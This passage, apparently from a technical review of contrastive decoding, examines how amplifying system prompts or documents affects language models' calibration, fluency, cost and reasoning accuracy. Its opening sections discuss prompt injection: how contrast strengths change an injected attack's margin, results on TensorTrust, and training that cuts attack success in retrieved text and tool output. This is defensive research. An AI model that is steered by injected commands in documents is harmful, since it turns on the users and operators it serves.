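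Methods that amplify both the system prompt and the document need a separate strength for each. *Two Views, Two Strengths* used a strength of 1 for its directive and 0.5 for its passage. With an interaction of −1, adding the system prompt's difference at 1 and the document's at 0.5 gives a margin of −0.5 + 2 − 1.25 = +0.25, while setting both strengths to 1 gives −1. A negative strength for the document would weaken the attack further, but also the evidence the model needs for a useful answer.

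The example covers one token and assumes the same numbers apply throughout. In practice, the two predictions become more similar once the model starts following the attack, so contrast would have to change the outcome early.

### Evidence on injection through documents

Few studies seem to have tested whether prompt contrast makes a model more or less vulnerable to injected documents. The closest result is the small, uncertain gain on TensorTrust, where the attacks were in the user's message and so appeared in both paths. The tests with false passages show that CAD can amplify a false statement, but a model might treat a hidden command differently.

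A direct test would place the same attacks in retrieved documents and compare two baselines, one without the system prompt and one without the document, at several contrast strengths. It would also need to include harmless documents, because a model that ignored every document would resist every attack but be useless for answering questions from the documents.

Training is a strong alternative to contrast as a defence. Mishra and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on attacks presented in different ways, such as in retrieved text or software tool output, and rewarded the model for reasoning from the legitimate evidence. On school mathematics problems, the success rate of attacks in retrieved text fell from 65.5% to 6.1%, while the model still solved 78% to 82% of problems that contained no attack. After training on both retrieved text and tool output, the average success rate across all the ways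 of presenting an attack was 13.9%.

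## Effects on fluency, calibration and cost

Amplifying text by contrast changes the probabilities a model gives its answers, even when the text is true and harmless. This matters when software uses those probabilities, for example to decide which questions to pass to a person.

### The effect on confidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. To see how contrast affects this, take a choice between two answers. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and the combination rule becomes

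guided log-odds = (1 + α) × prompted log-odds − α × baseline log-odds

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 0.70 with the prompt and 0.50 without it. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so at α = 1 the guided log-odds are 1.69, a probability of about 0.84. The model still picks the same answer and is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 14 points. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 both with and without the prompt, the guided probability is also 0.90.

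Lowering the temperature also makes a model more confident, but the adjustment doesn't depend on what the model would have predicted without the prompt. A temperature of 0.5 always doubles the prompted log-odds. The table compares the two methods, with values in percent.

| With prompt | Without prompt | Contrast, α = 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 84 | 84 |
| 84 | 84 | 84 | 96 |
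| 90 | 90 | 90 | 99 |
| 70 | 90 | 38 | 84 |

Unlike a lower temperature, contrast can reduce the leading answer's probability, as in the last row, where it turns a right answer into a wrong one. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, lowering the temperature without contrast raised the mean score on passage questions by only 0.2 points, while contrast with two baselines raised it by 4.0.

Overconfidence from contrast is also harder to correct than overconfidence from temperature. Each temperature-adjusted probability corresponds to a single original one, so software can reverse the change. In the first two rows, contrast gives 84% both times, but if the prompted path is well calibrated, the answers are right 70% of the time in one case and 84% in the other. No correction that uses only the guided probability can fix both. Software could instead report the prompted path's probability, which it has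 already computed, and could also use the gap between the paths as a warning. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of contrast to estimate a model's uncertainty.

All of this assumes that the prompted path is well calibrated, but people usually use contrast because the model gives its prompt too little weight. If answers with a prompted probability of 0.70 are right 84% of the time, contrast at α = 1 makes the model well calibrated. Contrast could therefore improve calibration on counterfactual passages, where models often give the passage's answer too low a probability, but worsen it on ordinary passages.

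Contrast can also magnify errors in the scores themselves. *EpiCoDe* (2025) analyses this for contrast between a strong model and a weak one. The same algebra applies to two prompts. If the errors on both paths have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, contrast multiplies that variance by

(1 + α)² + α² − 2α(1 + α)ρ

At α = 1 this equals 5 − 4ρ. Perfectly correlated errors cancel, leaving the variance unchanged. A correlation of 0.9 raises the variance by 40%, and independent errors multiply it by five. Two prompts that differ by a few words probably produce more similar errors than a full prompt and an empty one, which is another reason to use matched baselines.

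### Missing calibration measurements

No published study appears to have measured calibration error under CFG or CAD, so the derivation goes beyond the evidence. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) provides a suitable measure. It defines calibration error separately for each way of choosing tokens, as the average gap between the model's confidence and the true probability for the answers that method produces. Applying this measure to guided and ordinary answers to the same questions would show whether contrast makes models overconfident in practice.

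The closest calibration measurement is in *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which uses contrasts between a model's likelihoods to judge whether statements are true, not to steer text. Its score had the lowest average calibration error of the methods compared, at 0.115, but another measure did better in six of the eight languages. The advantage came mainly from Hindi and Thai, where the score did little to separate true statements from false ones, so a low average error doesn't guarantee a useful signal. The score's error also rose from 0.1 when true and false statements were balanced to 0.4 when they were most imbalanced.

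### Too much and too little variety

Calibration can also apply to whole texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, which is the average surprisal (negative log-probability) it assigns to its own text, with the average surprisal it assigns to human text. In a calibrated model the two are equal. Too much entropy makes the model's text incoherent, and too little makes it repetitive.

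In measurements of models with up to 72 billion parameters, those without instruction tuning had too much entropy, and it rose as their texts grew longer. On prose, larger models were hardly better than small ones. Lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens reduces entropy but makes the model worse at predicting human text. Instruction tuning has the same two effects, and the largest tuned models already have too little entropy.

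Sanchez and colleagues found that contrast lowers entropy. It might therefore make long texts from an untuned model more coherent and those from a large chat model more repetitive, but Cao and colleagues did not test contrast.

### Fluency in masked diffusion models

The most detailed measurements of fluency under guidance come from masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) tested guidance on LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters. They used 200 prompts for each of 13 subtasks, such as using a set of given words, avoiding commas or expressing a sentiment. For each prompt, the model wrote 24 texts of 64 tokens at each guidance weight (the same as α) from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and the researchers used a fixed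 rule to check whether each text met the requirement.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by how success changed with strength. They did the same for a second model, Dream-7B.

| Type of prompt | LLaDA (%) | Dream-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs guidance | 62 | 63 |
| Succeeds without guidance | 23 | 21 |
| Harmed by guidance | 9 | 10 |
| Fails either way | 4 | 3 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 3 |

Every subtask included some prompts that needed guidance and some that did not. In LLaDA, the share that needed it ranged from 27.5% on two subtasks about how often a word or letter appears to 93% on the subtask of using ten given words. On the word-frequency subtask, guidance harmed the responses to 29% of prompts.

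The share of prompts counted as needing guidance is probably too high. A prompt was counted if its success rate at the best of the eight non-zero strengths was more than ten percentage points above its rate without guidance. With only 24 texts at each strength, chance alone often produces a gap that large. A prompt with a true success rate of 50% at every strength, including zero, would meet this test about 63% of the time.

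The average gain is more reliable. LLaDA's success rate across all 13 subtasks rose from 53% without guidance to 71% at α = 0.5, stayed near 71% up to α = 2, and fell to 65% at α = 4.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-2 to measure perplexity on seven subtasks. Perplexity is how hard a text is for a model to predict, expressed as a number of equally likely choices per token. Lower values usually mean more fluent text. The table shows perplexity for five of the subtasks at α = 0 → 0.5 → 2 → 4.

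| Subtask | Success (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Use 3 given words | 69 → 86 → 84 → 77 | 43 → 32 → 45 → 124 |
| Use 10 given words | 38 → 64 → 73 → 63 | 40 → 32 → 51 → 128 |
| Control length | 33 → 88 → 81 → 57 | 255 → 121 → 257 → 1,364 |
| Express a sentiment | 59 → 67 → 64 → 58 | 84 → 31 → 53 → 132 |
| Meet several constraints | 60 → 80 → 87 → 79 | 75 → 35 → 55 → 130 |

Perplexity was lowest at α = 0.5 on all seven subtasks, so weak guidance produced more predictable text than no guidance. At α = 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11 times its minimum. Low perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is good, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. But an 11-fold rise, from 121 to 1,364, almost certainly means the text got worse.

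Stopping guidance early avoided some of the damage. For each prompt, the researchers estimated the earliest point at which the model could finish without guidance and succeed about as often. On three of the subtasks, between 55% and 78% of the tokens were still blank at the median stopping point. Switching guidance off there lowered perplexity on 11 of the 12 subtasks where they could compare it, for example from 78 to 33 on avoiding commas, and raised it from 50 to 64 on the other.

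Success with early stopping was statistically no more than three points lower than with full guidance on all 13 subtasks. However, this result includes prompts for which the researchers found no safe stopping point, so guidance stayed on and the difference was zero. Without these prompts, five of 12 subtasks missed the three-point margin.

### What this means for ordinary models

Ordinary models use the same formula, and many also do best at a moderate strength. The exact shares and strengths are less likely to apply to them, because LLaDA's unguided text had a perplexity of 255 on the length subtask, which left unusual room to improve, and because 64 tokens is much shorter than many chatbot answers.

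The advice to stop guidance early may not apply to ordinary models either. A diffusion model can fill in the last sentence in an early pass, but an ordinary model writes it last, so it may need guidance at the end if its answer has to finish with a set phrase.

Comparable fluency measurements for ordinary chat models seem to be missing. Kim and colleagues warn that SyRuP's trained scorer could make a model favour high-scoring tokens over natural writing, but they didn't measure fluency separately. Every guidance method in *Two Views, Two Strengths* shortened Mistral 7B's answers. Shorter answers suit a quiz, but this result doesn't show how contrast affects a long explanation. In a useful test, people would rate fluency at several strengths while a program checks whether the same answers follow the instruction.

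### Time and memory

Kim and colleagues measured how much running Qwen2.5-1.5B twice per token slows generation. Ordinary generation took 24.4 milliseconds per token, and contrast alone took 49.1, about twice as long. Adding SyRuP's trained scorer raised this to 53.0 milliseconds. A method that tries several continuations before choosing each token took 410.3 milliseconds.

Using more baselines makes generation slower. The two-baseline method in *Two Views, Two Strengths* took 3.1 times as long as plain sampling, even though the software ran all three paths in one batch.

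How much computation CAD adds depends on whether one counts model runs or tokens. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes CAD as requiring twice the computation of ordinary generation because it runs the model twice. The 18% in the six-model comparison is an increase in tokens, and it would be larger with longer answers. Suppose the full prompt has 1,000 tokens and the question alone has 50. With a 10-token answer, the baseline path adds 60 tokens to 1,010, or 6%. With a 1,000-token answer, it adds 1,050 to 2,000, or 53%. The delay grows by a larger percentage than the token count because a model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time.

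Each path also needs its own cache of stored calculations. In the SyRuP test, the extra cache raised peak memory use only from 2.9 to 3.0 gigabytes, because the model's parameters, which both paths share, used most of the memory. The caches take up a larger share of memory when conversations are long or a server handles many users at once.

The two paths generally can't share a cache when their system prompts differ, because the stored calculations for each token depend on all the text before it. A change at the end leaves the earlier calculations valid, and *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to save memory. Its baseline adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" after the existing text, so it can reuse the main path's cache and process only a few extra tokens. The method also applies guidance only at tokens where the model's entropy is high.

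### Access to a model's scores

Contrast requires the next-token scores from both paths and software that can choose a token and add it to each path. Log-probabilities work as well as raw logits. Anyone who runs an open model can read these scores, and published tests of contrast have relied almost entirely on open models.

Amplification is harder to apply to hosted models because a provider may return no token scores, or only those of the most likely tokens. There seems to be no current survey of which providers return enough scores. *Two Views, Two Strengths* lists the need for an accessible output distribution among its method's limitations.

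A service that returns only the most likely tokens can omit the probabilities that matter most for contrast. Suppose it returns the top 20 tokens, and "Sorry" has a probability of 30% with the system prompt but doesn't make the list without it. Contrast would raise this kind of token most, but the user can't calculate by how much. If the last token on the list without the prompt has a probability of 1%, the user knows only that the ratio for "Sorry" is at least 30. The user would also have to request the answer one token at a time, both with and without the system prompt.

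A provider could avoid these problems by running contrast on its own servers, since it already has the scores. Developers who use hosted models may therefore have to wait for the provider to offer a strength setting.

### Models that reason before answering

Yang and colleagues tested guidance on models that reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1-7B and three sizes of Qwen3. Constant guidance, at α = 0.5, contrasted each problem with a baseline that apparently replaced the problem with "OUTPUT ERROR". Selective guidance used the shared cache and acted only when entropy exceeded a threshold. Neither method amplified a system prompt. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, averaged over eight runs. The selective results use a threshold of 1.0.

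| Model | Ordinary (%) | Constant guidance (%) | Selective guidance (%) | Tokens guided selectively (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2 | 48.3 | 62.9 | 21.1 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6 | 72.9 | 82.9 | 9.0 |

Constant guidance lowered accuracy in four of the five models, while selective guidance raised it in all of them. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, guiding only the tokens with an entropy of 1.5 or less lowered accuracy to 71.7%, and guiding only those above 1.5 raised it to 78.3%. This suggests that guidance lowers accuracy when it disturbs steps the model was already confident about.

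Some of these differences may be due to chance. At a threshold of 2.0, the method changed the scores for only about one in 10,000 of Ling-mini's tokens, yet accuracy rose by five points. In a test on DeepSeek-R1-7B, using "apple" as the contrasting phrase also improved on ordinary generation, though by less than "OUTPUT ERROR" did, so the phrase's meaning explains only part of the gain.

Selective guidance may also have helped DeepSeek-R1-7B stop repeating itself. When the model always took its most likely token, its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions were highly repetitive, and it scored 29.3%. Constant guidance raised the score to 32.3% and selective guidance to 51.5%.

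Across five benchmarks, constant guidance took 2.7 times as long as ordinary generation with Qwen3-14B and 2.4 times as long with Ling-mini. Selective guidance at a threshold of 1.0 took almost exactly as long as ordinary generation with Qwen3-14B, which the researchers attribute partly to shorter reasoning.

Few studies have tested whether contrast makes reasoning models follow system prompts. *Two Views, Two Strengths* used Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off. IHDec, a related method, barely helped a Qwen3-8B model trained to reason about which instruction takes priority.

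Written reasoning appears in both paths, so it could weaken the contrast, as earlier replies in a long conversation can. The contrast might then matter most near the start of the reasoning, before the model has restated its instructions.

Instructions about how a model should reason would be a good test of prompt contrast. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open reasoning models to reason in a particular language, format or length, and even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of cases. Compliance fell further on harder problems. *ReasonIF* tried reasoning over several turns and additional training as remedies, but not prompt contrast.
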